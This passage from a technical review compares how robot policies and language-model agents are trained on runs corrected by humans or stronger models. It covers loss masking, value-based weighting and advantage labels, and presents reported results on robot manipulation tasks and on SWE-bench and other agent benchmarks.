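A_v is the change in the log-odds of success from this step to the next. A_e is n(s) − n(s′) − 1, which is zero for a step that makes normal progress and −1 for a step that makes no progress. The formula therefore emphasises staying on course when success is in doubt, and speed when success is likely.

Suppose p is 0.2 and a step with normal progress raises it to 0.3. A_v is then 0.54, and the weight is about 1.4. If p is 0.9 and stays there while the robot makes no progress, the weight is about 0.28. Demonstrations and human steps have a weight of 1, and model steps from failed runs have 0.

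Fang and colleagues tested HABC on a two-armed robot that had to put a marker in a soft pouch and zip it, open a flat paper bag and put a bottle in it, and fill a snack bag and close its drawstring. They started from Physical Intelligence's earlier π0.5 model and 200 demonstrations per task, and added 100 runs per round. People took over in about half of the failing runs. The success rates, from 50 trials each, were:

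| Training | Pencil pouch | Paper bag | Snack bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 36% | 44% | 12% |
| HABC, first stage | 60% | 78% | 22% |
| HABC, best checkpoint after more rounds | 92% | 88% | 38% |

The last row reflects not only the method but also extra data and the choice of the best checkpoint. The first-stage results allow a fairer comparison because HABC and the other online methods had the same training budget.

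One of those methods used masked training, with half of each batch from demonstrations and half from interventions. It did worse than training on demonstrations alone on the pencil pouch and the snack bag. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the equal split, which made the policy train too much on the unusual states where people intervene. This explanation seems plausible. With a 36% success rate, 100 runs on the pencil-pouch task would include about 64 failures and 32 takeovers, compared with 200 demonstrations. If corrections took no more steps than demonstrations, an equal split would give each human intervention step at least six times the weight of a demonstration step.

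DexHiL also gave interventions half of the loss, and this helped in its trials. Its dataset had far fewer demonstrations of ordinary behaviour whose weight this split would reduce, so the best split probably depends on the dataset.

The masked baseline also differed from HABC in using none of the policy's successful runs. HABC's advantage might come from those extra data, the value-based weights, or the rule about who gets credit. A version of HABC with only the first estimate still beat all the other baselines, and adding the second shortened successful runs by 32 to 162 frames, depending on the task. But no experiment changed only the labelling rule. Under the data-collection protocol, people who took over finished the task themselves, so many corrected runs may have had no later policy steps to label.

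HABC's weights also give some idea of how useful the model's steps were. In successful stretches, the model's steps had an average weight of 0.68 to 0.86 before scaling. When a later version applied the same formula to human interventions, the average was 0.95 to 1.1. By this measure, the model's successful stretches contained more wasted motion than the human's corrections.

### Labels that the policy can read

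A policy can train on its own mistakes without learning to repeat them if labels distinguish them from better actions. RECAP, the method behind π\*0.6, uses a critic to estimate which actions were better than usual. In Yang and colleagues' implementation, the policy's instruction then ends with "Advantage: true" or "Advantage: false". The policy learns which actions go with each label, and at deployment it always gets "true".

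In the drifting state, 80 model steps steer straight and 20 human steps steer 10° left. If the model steps are all labelled "false", a flexible enough policy learns to go straight under "false" and steer 10° left under "true". At deployment, it does what a masked policy would do. But RECAP can also label a good model step "true", which would fill some of the gaps in coverage that a mask leaves.

Yang and colleagues label all human corrections "true", along with the 10% of the model's steps with the highest estimated advantage, and they present this as the original RECAP procedure. *ROVE* likewise describes RECAP as assuming that interventions are good. A clumsy correction therefore affects the policy just as it would under a masked loss.

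That assumption is hard to defend for humanoid robots. In the ROVE experiments, the operator wore a motion-capture system and a headset, and had to match the robot's posture before taking over. Even skilled operators often hesitated or pulled the robot's hand back at first. ROVE therefore divides a corrected run into the policy's part, an adaptation period while the operator gets used to the robot's position, and the recovery.

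Each step subtracts one point, and a failure subtracts 500. In a corrected run, the 500-point penalty comes at the end of the adaptation period, so it lowers the estimated value of both the policy's steps before the takeover and the human's first steps. Later human steps have no guaranteed label, because an action sequence gets the good label only if its estimated advantage is in the top 30%, whether the policy or the human chose it.

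ROVE's critic is also deliberately optimistic. An ordinary critic estimates the average outcome from a state, so many poor attempts there make the estimate low. ROVE weights errors by 0.7 when the outcome was better than the estimate and by 0.3 when it was worse. If half the attempts from a state score −100 and half score −600, the average is −350, but ROVE's estimate is −250. Slow or clumsy recoveries therefore lower the state's estimated value less than they would with an ordinary critic.

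The two tasks were erasing a whiteboard (20 trials) and putting bread in a toaster (30 trials). HG-DAgger, trained on the same corrected runs, did worse than the policy trained only on demonstrations, and often hesitated. The paper doesn't specify whether this baseline masked the policy's own steps, so training on them could have contributed to the problem. But one would also expect hesitation from a policy that copied operators while they were adapting.

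Over three rounds, ROVE's success rate rose from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard task and from 56.7% to 86.7% on the toaster task. Each round added 69 to 104 new runs, so these gains come partly from more data. In a better-controlled comparison that used the same robot runs for both methods, ROVE had a higher average success rate than RECAP.

A further test moved the 500-point penalty from the end of the adaptation period to the moment of takeover. In the paper's table, success on the whiteboard task fell from 80% to 50%, but the 50% version also used a longer planning horizon for the critic. With the longer horizon and the original penalty timing, success was 65%. The two versions that differ only in penalty timing therefore had 13 and 10 successes in 20 trials each, which is weak evidence that the timing matters.

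ROVE's records also show that a mask can discard most of the data. People controlled the robot for only 4.5% of the time in the toaster runs, because they usually waited until it had failed three to five times to insert the bread. On the whiteboard task, they controlled it for 25.5% of the time.

### Weighting every step by its value

ALOE keeps all the recorded steps in the loss and treats human and model steps alike. It weights each sequence of actions by exp(A/β), where A is the sequence's estimated advantage and β = 0.5, with a limit on extreme values. An advantage of 0.5 gives a weight of about 2.7, and an advantage of −0.5 gives about 0.37.

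The result depends on how well the critic estimates advantages from data that mixes the policy's actions with a person's. A critic that learns from what happened later in a run may give a high value to a bad state because a person rescued the robot from it. The policy would then get credit for a rescue it can't perform. Yang and colleagues avoid this with the kind of target that RLIF uses, extended from single steps to sequences of actions. The value after each sequence is based on how the current policy would continue without the human. The team also ends the policy's segment when a person takes over and labels that segment a failure.

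They tested ALOE on four tasks with two-armed robots, again starting from π0.5. One baseline, advantage-weighted regression (AWR), used the same kind of weights but took its values from the returns in the record. Another copied successful data without any value estimates. The success rates, from 60 trials each, were:

| Training | Packing a phone | Folding laundry | Sorting products | Phone assembly |
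|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying successful data | 43.3% | 43.0% | 82.0% | 55.0% |
| AWR | 65.0% | 52.2% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| RECAP | not tested | not tested | not tested | 70.0% |
| ALOE | 80.0% | 58.7% | 87.0% | 95.0% |

The first baseline, which the paper calls DAgger, may not leave the model's own actions out of the loss, because the successful data it trains on could include the model's own successful runs. The results are better evidence about critics than about masking, because AWR and ALOE use the same records and differ mainly in how they estimate value.

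A poor critic may be worse than none. When the team replaced the products in the sorting task with unfamiliar ones, the success rate was 62.5% for copying successful data, 38.8% for AWR and 68.8% for ALOE. Replacing a simple mask with value-based weights therefore adds a new source of error, the critic.

The potential benefit of keeping the policy's own actions in the loss grows as the policy improves. During the phone-assembly project, the human's share of the frames fell from 81.2% to 6.0%. A loss that masked the policy's actions would have used most of the new data early on, but ignored 94% of it by the end. Some of the ignored frames came from failed attempts, so not all of that 94% would have been useful.

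### Corrections without retraining, or without a robot

Robotics teams can also learn from a takeover without changing the policy. In *OOPSIERECOVER* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026), a person corrects the robot and describes the problem in words, for example that a mug should stay upright. A vision-language model then writes a small program that detects when the correction applies and assigns a penalty to bad behaviour. The vision-language model revises the program if the average penalty isn't higher just before the takeover than during the human's correction.

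When the robot later gets into a similar situation, the VLA proposes several action sequences and the system picks the one with the lowest predicted cost. The VLA's steps before a takeover thus serve as examples of what to avoid, and no loss trains it to copy them.

With three to six corrections per task on a physical arm, Bahety and colleagues' method averaged 61.0% task progress, against 35.1% for the next-best method. In simulation, they also fine-tuned a version of HG-DAgger on five to eight interventions per task. This version improved when the robot started from the same situations as in the recordings, but not when the objects or the scene changed. They mention no demonstrations in that fine-tuning, so it was a hard test of learning from interventions alone. Their own method also had an advantage in simulation because it used the simulator's physics to predict the results of each action.

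*HIL-UMI* (Han, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) never executes the model's actions, so none enter the training data. A person performs the task with a handheld gripper while the policy makes predictions from the same camera images. When the person's movement differs enough from the predictions, the person records a demonstration from that point to the end of the subtask.

On a table-clearing task, HIL-UMI scored about five points higher than HG-DAgger on a 100-point progress scale. Each result averages only ten trials, and HIL-UMI also used "good" and "bad" labels that HG-DAgger didn't have. The difference in collection time is much clearer. HIL-UMI took 73 milliseconds per frame and HG-DAgger took 413. If the robot recorded 30 frames per second, HG-DAgger needed about 12 seconds of work for each second of training data.

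However, the method that relies on disagreement with the policy never lets the policy make its own mistakes. It can identify unfamiliar situations, but the data won't include a dropped cup or a half-closed drawer unless the person creates one.

### Recovery from staged failures

People can also stage failures. In *EgoRecovery*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026) arranged objects as they might be after a mistake, then recorded recoveries done with a remotely controlled robot and with a person's own hands. Fang and colleagues mention another method, RaC (2025), which scales up recovery and correction data for long tasks by having people intervene in robot runs.

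EgoRecovery's data show how little ordinary demonstrations can teach about recovery. The following success rates average four tabletop tasks, with 20 trials per task from each kind of start:

| Training data | Normal start | Start from a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50 robot demonstrations | 37.5% | 0% |
| The same, with 300 ordinary demonstrations by hand | 45.0% | 0% |
| 50 robot demonstrations and 50 robot recoveries | 56.3% | 52.5% |
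| The same, with 300 recoveries by hand | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| The same data, trained with EgoRecovery | 80.0% | 85.0% |

Recoveries by hand were about ten times as fast to collect as robot recoveries, but couldn't replace them. With 300 recoveries by hand and none by the robot, the policy succeeded in only 8.8% of attempts that started from a failure.

A human hand and a robot gripper move differently, so EgoRecovery doesn't use the hand's movements as targets for the robot. Instead, it summarises each recovery as four numbers that describe how much movement remains over a short period, but not its direction. The policy learns to predict these numbers from both hand and robot recoveries. It also learns a gate that estimates whether a recovery is needed, and the predicted numbers affect the robot's actions only to the extent that the gate is open.

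A mask limits the training of those four numbers to the corrective part of each recording. Without it, the success rate when starting from a failure fell from 85% (68 of 80 trials) to 55% (44 of 80). People chose all the actions in these data, so the mask separates corrections from ordinary human movement, rather than removing the model's steps as in HG-DAgger. The result supports marking where a correction begins and ends, but it isn't evidence for or against copying the model's actions.

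When Ge and colleagues left the gate open all the time, the success rate fell from 80% to 70% when the robot started normally, and from 85% to 70% when it started from a failure. Recovery information can therefore interfere with ordinary behaviour if the policy uses it at the wrong time.

When the robot started normally, adding robot recoveries raised its success rate from 37.5% to 56.3%. Some of that gain may come from having twice as many robot recordings, since each recovery recording also continues into the ordinary task. The policy may also have made the same mistakes as before and recovered from more of them. Testing whether it had learned to avoid them would have required counting how often it made them, which success rates don't measure.

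## Experiments with language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by writing text. At each turn it writes some reasoning and a command, such as a request to open a file, and then reads the computer's reply before its next turn. The record of a run is one long text, and if another model or a person takes over partway through, it contains turns by two writers. The most direct test of the mask on such records used a stronger model as the second writer, which made it easy to collect hundreds of corrected runs and train on them with and without the mask.

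### Two masks on one sequence of tokens

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the tokens of a run are x₁, x₂ and so on, the training loss is

L = −Σₖ mₖ · log π(xₖ | x₁, …, xₖ₋₁) / Σₖ mₖ

Each term is low when the model gives a high probability to the next token, given everything before it. The weight mₖ only determines whether token k counts as a target. A token with weight 0 still stays in the input for all later tokens.

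Ordinary agent training already masks the loss, giving weight 0 to the instructions, the user's messages and the tool outputs, which the agent never has to write, and weight 1 to every agent turn. The masked loss for corrected runs also gives weight 0 to the turns written by the model that needed correcting. A paper may call either one "masking the loss", so they are easy to confuse. Training on a corrected run with only the ordinary mask still counts as unmasked training, because it keeps every agent turn regardless of who wrote it.

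Here is an invented coding run in which a student, the model in training, works for ten turns and a stronger expert finishes the job:

| Part of the run | Tokens | Weight under the ordinary mask | Weight under the masked loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and bug report | 1,500 | 0 | 0 |
| Student's turns 1–10 | 2,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Tool outputs after those turns | 12,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Expert's turns 11–18 | 1,600 | 1 | 1 |
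| Tool outputs after those turns | 8,000 | 0 | 0 |

Under the ordinary mask, the student wrote 56% of the target tokens. The masked loss removes the student's tokens from the targets but keeps them in the context, so the expert's first turn still follows 14,000 tokens of the student's work and its results. To predict that turn well, the model has to use this context, and the gradient passes back through its processing of the masked turns. The model can therefore learn to respond to its own mistakes without learning to write them. The argument about a model's own actions as evidence also supports training this way.

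### On-policy expert corrections

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, tested this mask on software repair. The agent receives a code repository with a bug. It has to find the bug, edit the code and submit a patch, which can take up to 80 turns. They collected and used corrected runs as follows:

1. Draw a switch turn at random between 0 and 30.
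2. Let the student work on the task until that turn.
3. Let the expert continue from the same repository and the same history. The software converts the history to the expert's format, but nothing tells the expert that another model wrote the earlier turns.
4. Run the unit tests on the final patch, and keep the run only if the patch passes all of them.
5. Discard runs that ended before the switch and runs with too much repetition.
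6. Fine-tune the student on the expert's turns, with its own turns masked.

In one of these runs, the student failed to find the bug in its first 29 turns. The expert then found it, wrote and tested a patch, and solved the task.

The repetition filter removes a run if the agent takes an identical action three times in a row or reads files 20 or more times in a row. Unit tests don't catch these runs, because an agent can get stuck in a loop and still solve an easy task. The filter removed 8.46% of the samples for a student with 7 billion parameters and 3.63% for one with 32 billion.

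Both students were versions of Qwen2.5-Coder that had already trained on complete runs by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude was also the expert for the 32B student. For the 7B student, Lauffer and colleagues used a cheaper open model with 32 billion parameters. They tested the larger student on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues from GitHub, and the smaller one on SWE-bench Lite, which has 300. The share of issues solved was:

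| Training | 7B student, Lite | 32B student, Verified |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 13.3% | 31.2% |
| Masked | 17% | 40% |
| Unmasked | 17% | 31.8% |
| Masked, without the repetition filter | 11% | 36.4% |

The 32B student solved 41 more issues after masked training than after unmasked training, which was hardly better than no training. The mask made no difference for the 7B student.

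At 32B, training on the corrected runs without a mask may have been worse than leaving them out. The masked model, which scored 40%, trained on 961 corrected runs and 2,000 complete runs by Claude. Training on 2,000 complete runs alone gave about 34.4%, which is higher than the unmasked model's score. This comparison assumes that the unmasked model trained on the same mixture as the masked one.

Lauffer and colleagues also had GPT-5 classify the failed runs by cause. Among those that ended with a submitted patch, GPT-5 attributed 40.8% to a failure to follow instructions for the starting 32B model, 24.2% after masked training and 47.0% after unmasked training. The unmasked model seems to have kept the old model's habits, as expected from the pull towards the old policy. These classifications come from one AI judge, but a similar procedure in earlier work agreed with human labels 87% of the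 time.

That pull doesn't explain everything. When Lauffer and colleagues trained the 32B student only on its own successful runs, its performance fell sharply, although in theory copying its own successes should have helped a little. One possible cause is repetition that the filter misses. The filter catches only two simple patterns, so an agent that alternates between two useless commands would pass, and a long series of nearly identical actions can have a large effect on the gradient.

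The lack of an effect at 7B is also hard to interpret. The expert was weaker, and the trained model solved only about 11 more issues than the starting model, so a modest effect of the mask could easily have been missed. Every 7B training mixture in the main comparison of data sources also contained 1,000 complete Claude runs, which Lauffer and colleagues had found necessary for stable training. They tested only weights of 0 and 1 on the student's turns, so a reduced weight like the one IWR gives to model steps might have worked better than either.

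### Switching at a random turn

A person usually takes over because something has gone wrong. In these experiments the switch came at a random turn, so the expert took over from good work as well as bad. This removes the supervisor's selection bias, but filtering the runs by unit tests introduces another. In the main collection for the 32B student, 62.3% of the runs ended with a working patch and the rest were excluded from the training data, so situations that Claude couldn't rescue are underrepresented. Late switches also come only from runs that lasted that long.

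The results are therefore good evidence about how to weight the student's turns, but weaker evidence about human interventions. If a person takes over just after a mistake, the turns before the takeover are probably worse than those before a random switch, so copying them would do more harm. But a person's corrections might be worse than Claude's, in which case masked training would help less.

To see whether the time of the switch mattered, Lauffer and colleagues divided the corrected runs for the 32B student into three groups. They trained a separate model on 372 runs from each group, mixed with 372 complete expert runs:

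| Switch turn | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| 0–6 | 31.0% |
| 7–15 | 32.4% |
| 16–30 | 32.6% |

They conclude that later switching helps more, but the first and last groups differ by only eight issues out of 500, which could easily be chance. The effect is at least plausible, because a run with an early switch contains little of the student's behaviour and resembles an ordinary demonstration. Zhao and colleagues' robot-drawer experiment showed a much larger advantage for late takeovers.

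Another measurement suggests why early switches might add little. Lauffer and colleagues generated 50 runs per model on each of ten tasks, converted the history at every turn into a list of numbers representing its content, and measured how far the students' histories were from the expert's. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose steeply until turn 30, and then rose more slowly, even though the students had trained to imitate that expert. Covariate shift in a language agent includes changes in its own earlier words as well as in the files, since it reads both.

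As the student improves, its old turns also become less similar to what it would now do. Collecting new corrected runs between rounds of training would help, as it does in DAgger. Lauffer and colleagues suggest this but used a fixed set of runs in their main experiments.

### A teacher's label for every turn

Like other intervention data, on-policy expert corrections lack expert actions for the turns before the takeover. If the student edits the wrong file at turn 5 and the expert takes over at turn 12, the data show how to undo the edit but not what to do at turn 5. DAgger would fill this gap by having the expert label those earlier turns with the action it would have taken. People find such labels hard to give, but a language-model expert can write its answer at any turn.

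Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, applied DAgger to software repair. A teacher model labels every turn, regardless of which model acted. In one version, control switches at random between teacher and student, as in the original DAgger. In another, the student acts until a randomly chosen turn and the teacher finishes the run. On-policy expert corrections switch control in the same way, but here the teacher also labels the turns before the switch.

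Both versions of the method also mask the student's own actions, but they replace each one with a better action as the target. In the example, the target at turn 5 would be the teacher's choice of file, and the student's edit to the wrong file would remain in the history for turn 6.

This complicates the training sequence. The teacher's action at turn 5 was never executed, and the tool output that follows came from the student's action, so the teacher's action can't simply replace the student's in the record. Li, Qiang and colleagues pack turns with a shared history together and use a loss mask that keeps the gradient the same as training on each turn separately. Quality control is also a problem because, as Lauffer and colleagues point out, it is unclear how to use unit tests to judge an isolated action by the teacher. In their method, the expert finishes the task, so they can at least use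 the tests to judge the whole run.

The teacher was a Qwen3-Coder model with 30 billion parameters, and the students had 4 billion and 8 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, the version that chooses between teacher and student at every turn solved 27.3% of issues with the smaller student and 29.8% with the larger. The strongest competing method, on-policy distillation, solved 23.4% and 26.2%. In on-policy distillation, the student performs the whole run and learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to the student's tokens.

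The version with a single switch did better than both reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on complete teacher runs, but only about as well as on-policy distillation. These results support training on expert labels for states the student itself reaches. They don't show how much the labels before the switch contribute, because both versions have them. The models, training tasks and agent software also differ from Lauffer and colleagues', so the two methods' scores aren't comparable.

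### Corrections by people

The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes the SeerRay Team's agent, which operates phone apps by tapping, swiping and typing, and a system for collecting human corrections to it. Annotators correct the agent after a run fails rather than while it is running. They replay the run and look for the first key error, meaning the first wrong step that led to the failure. They record the correct action for that step, the type of error and a short reason. The correct action becomes the training target, and the steps before it become the history.

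Unlike a supervisor who takes over late, an annotator who has seen the whole run can go back and label the mistake, so the model can learn to avoid mistakes as well as recover from them. Labeling the right button on a screenshot is also probably easier than labeling the right steering angle.

Annotators label only the first key error because later ones are usually consequences of it. If the agent opens the wrong page at step 4, its next six taps may all be wrong only because it is on that page. This rule saves work but leaves those six states without a correction, and the agent may reach them again. The SeerRay Team therefore keeps the wrong step in the history and continues from there to generate examples of recovery.

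A teacher model produces further recoveries automatically. It scores every step the student takes, and when the scores stay low for several consecutive steps, it takes control for a limited number of steps before returning it to the student. These takeovers are timed similarly to those by the people who supervised Teegavarapu and colleagues' robot.

The finished agent completed 72.0% of tasks on the team's own benchmark, which uses real phones and apps, and 78.9% on AndroidWorld, a simulated one. Those scores also depend on several kinds of data and two stages of reinforcement learning, so they are weak evidence of how much the corrections alone helped.

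Human answers can also depend on information the agent doesn't have. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) studied replies by human operators in a customer-support service for a referral programme. The documents and customer records available to the agent fully supported only 74.8% of the 8,680 factual claims in those replies. About half of the other claims involved missing or incomplete customer data.

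Training on these replies with a masked loss would teach the agent to state things it can't check. The same problem arises when a driver brakes for a pedestrian outside the camera's view. A human's step can therefore be a poor training target even when the human was right. Stoianov and colleagues had a model rewrite the replies using only supported claims. An agent trained on the rewritten replies met the customer's need in 55.2% of test cases, compared with 80.4% for one trained on filtered runs by GPT-5.5. They suggest that the rewriting sometimes deleted claims the customer needed.

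### Errors followed by corrections

The masks so far depend on who wrote a turn, but another approach masks only the turns that were wrong. *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three simulated tasks: household chores in ALFWorld, online shopping in WebShop, and school science experiments in SciWorld.

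They first trained a small Llama 2 model on half of their expert runs. The small model then attempted the tasks from the other half while a larger model checked each action after it was executed. If the action was wrong, the larger model wrote the next turn, explaining the error in the first person, as if the small model had noticed it, and then correcting it. For example, if a customer wants a beige bath brush and the small model clicks on green, the larger model writes a turn that says this doesn't match the request and clicks on beige.

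Chen and colleagues kept 708 successful runs that contained such corrections. They retrained the original model from the start on these runs and the first half of the expert data. They gave the wrong turns weight 0 in the loss and all other turns weight 1, including the small model's own turns that the checker had accepted. Sirius treats robot data in a similar way.

The table shows the average reward on each test set, where 1 means complete success. "Seen" tests resemble the training tasks and "unseen" ones differ from them:

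| Training data and loss | WebShop | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen | SciWorld, seen | SciWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the expert runs | 0.555 | 0.702 | 0.667 | 0.656 | 0.541 |
| The same, with corrected runs, errors not masked | 0.595 | 0.816 | 0.719 | 0.620 | 0.576 |
| The same, with corrected runs, errors masked | 0.618 | 0.716 | 0.719 | 0.664 | 0.660 |

The paper gives averages of 0.624, 0.665 and 0.672 for the three rows, but the five scores in the last row average 0.675. Most of the gain came from adding the corrected runs, and masking the errors added about 0.01. Even without the mask, adding the corrected runs helped more than adding the other half of the expert data, which raised the average only to 0.636.

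On the seen ALFWorld tasks, the unmasked model completed about 114 of 140 tasks and the masked one 100. Chen and colleagues suggest that these tasks leave room for wrong actions, so a model that has also learned the errors explores more. An agent that opens the wrong cupboard loses only a turn, while one that buys the wrong brush in a shopping task can't try again. If every error in the data comes with its correction, a model that copies both may do little worse on tasks where mistakes can be undone. But the two models tied on the unseen ALFWorld tasks, where mistakes should be just as easy to undo, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

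These results are the main evidence against strict masking for language agents, but they don't directly contradict Lauffer and colleagues' 32B result. Chen and colleagues trained their unmasked model on isolated errors, each immediately followed by an explanation and a correction. The unmasked model in Lauffer and colleagues' work learned from stretches of up to 30 student turns, with no corrections until the switch. Those stretches give a model many more examples of continuing after a mistake without correcting it.

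### Masked loops

Agents often get stuck repeating an action that doesn't work. Stoianov and colleagues found that in about 5–7% of cases, their customer-support agent kept calling the same tool after getting an empty result, even when the software flagged the call as a repeat. Removing loops from the training data would not teach the agent to leave one, so they created examples in which the agent gets out of a loop.

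They took runs whose first tool call returned nothing and inserted two more copies of that call. The third call gets the live system's rejection message. The agent then leaves the support scenario in one version and continues as the original teacher did in the other. The inserted calls have weight 0 in the loss, and the response to the rejection is a training target.

The inserted calls clearly need a mask, because they are deliberately bad examples and, with weight 1, would train the agent to repeat itself. How well the method works is less clear. Stoianov and colleagues compared the two endings with each other, but not with training that lacked the loop examples or left the inserted calls unmasked, and they don't report how often the trained agents looped. They do report on answer quality. When 5% of the training data had the first kind of ending, a judge flagged 19.5% of the agent's answers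 for unsupported claims or broken rules, compared with 23.4% for the second kind.

The SeerRay Team treats natural loops in the same way, removing repeated steps from the training targets but leaving them in the history. If the agent eventually presses the back button or tries another route, that step is a target, and the history includes the failed attempts that led to it. Deleting the repeats from the history as well would make the same step look like a response to a page that was working normally.

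### Whose errors to recover from

In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also train only on correct steps and leave the wrong ones in the history. Their agents operate desktop software. AI critics judge each step, and the training data include correct steps from both failed and successful runs. This keeps good actions that a mask based on authorship would discard. But it relies on the critics' judgement of correctness, whereas an authorship mask needs only a record of who acted. The critics for planning and execution disagreed with human annotators about one time in ten.

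The system collects recoveries by restoring a failed run to a point where something went wrong and starting a new attempt from there, with advice drawn from other attempts at the same task. It also restarts successful runs from points where the agent is likely to make a mistake, to find new kinds of errors.

Bu and colleagues then tested whether it matters who made the errors. Each model trained on 100,000 steps, and in three of the four mixtures, 10% of the steps involved reflecting on an error. The first measure is success when the agent has to continue from a run that has already gone wrong, and the second is success on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop tasks:

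| Training data | Success after an error | Success on OSWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations, no reflection | 10.4% | 15.3% |
| The same, with 10% reflection on human errors | 11.5% | 16.1% |
| The same, with 10% reflection on agents' errors | 19.5% | 18.8% |
| Agents' runs throughout, with 10% reflection | 22.1% | 21.4% |

Reflection on human errors helped only slightly. People mostly made small slips that were immediately obvious, such as clicking in the wrong place. The agents more often misjudged their progress or followed a bad plan, and several steps could pass before anyone could tell. Replacing the reflection on human errors with reflection on agents' errors, while keeping the rest of the data the same, raised success after an error by 8 points.

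The errors came from three agents other than the model in training. This suggests that agents make similar enough mistakes for one agent to learn from another's, which would make old intervention data useful for longer. The experiment doesn't show whether training on the model's own errors would have worked even better.

Bu and colleagues' benchmark also measures how much a late takeover lowers success. It replays a mistake and a set number of the steps that followed, then lets the tested agent continue. Their larger model, trained on 800,000 steps, finished the task 41.8% of the time when it took over one step after the mistake and 33.2% when it took over five steps after. For OpenCUA-32B, another open agent, success fell from 37.2% to 25.9%. Bu and colleagues suggest that the computer has drifted further from the goal and that the longer record of bad steps misleads the agent. Masking those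 steps during training doesn't remove them from the agent's input when it runs, so it still has to learn not to rely on them.

Too much recovery data made the agent worse. With the training data fixed at 100,000 steps, success on OSWorld was highest when 10% of the steps involved reflection. At 30%, success fell to 14.8%, lower than with no reflection. Bu and colleagues attribute the drop to ineffective reflection. Even their final agents sometimes reflected too much and wasted their limited number of steps. Jiang and colleagues' robots similarly performed recovery motions when nothing was wrong.
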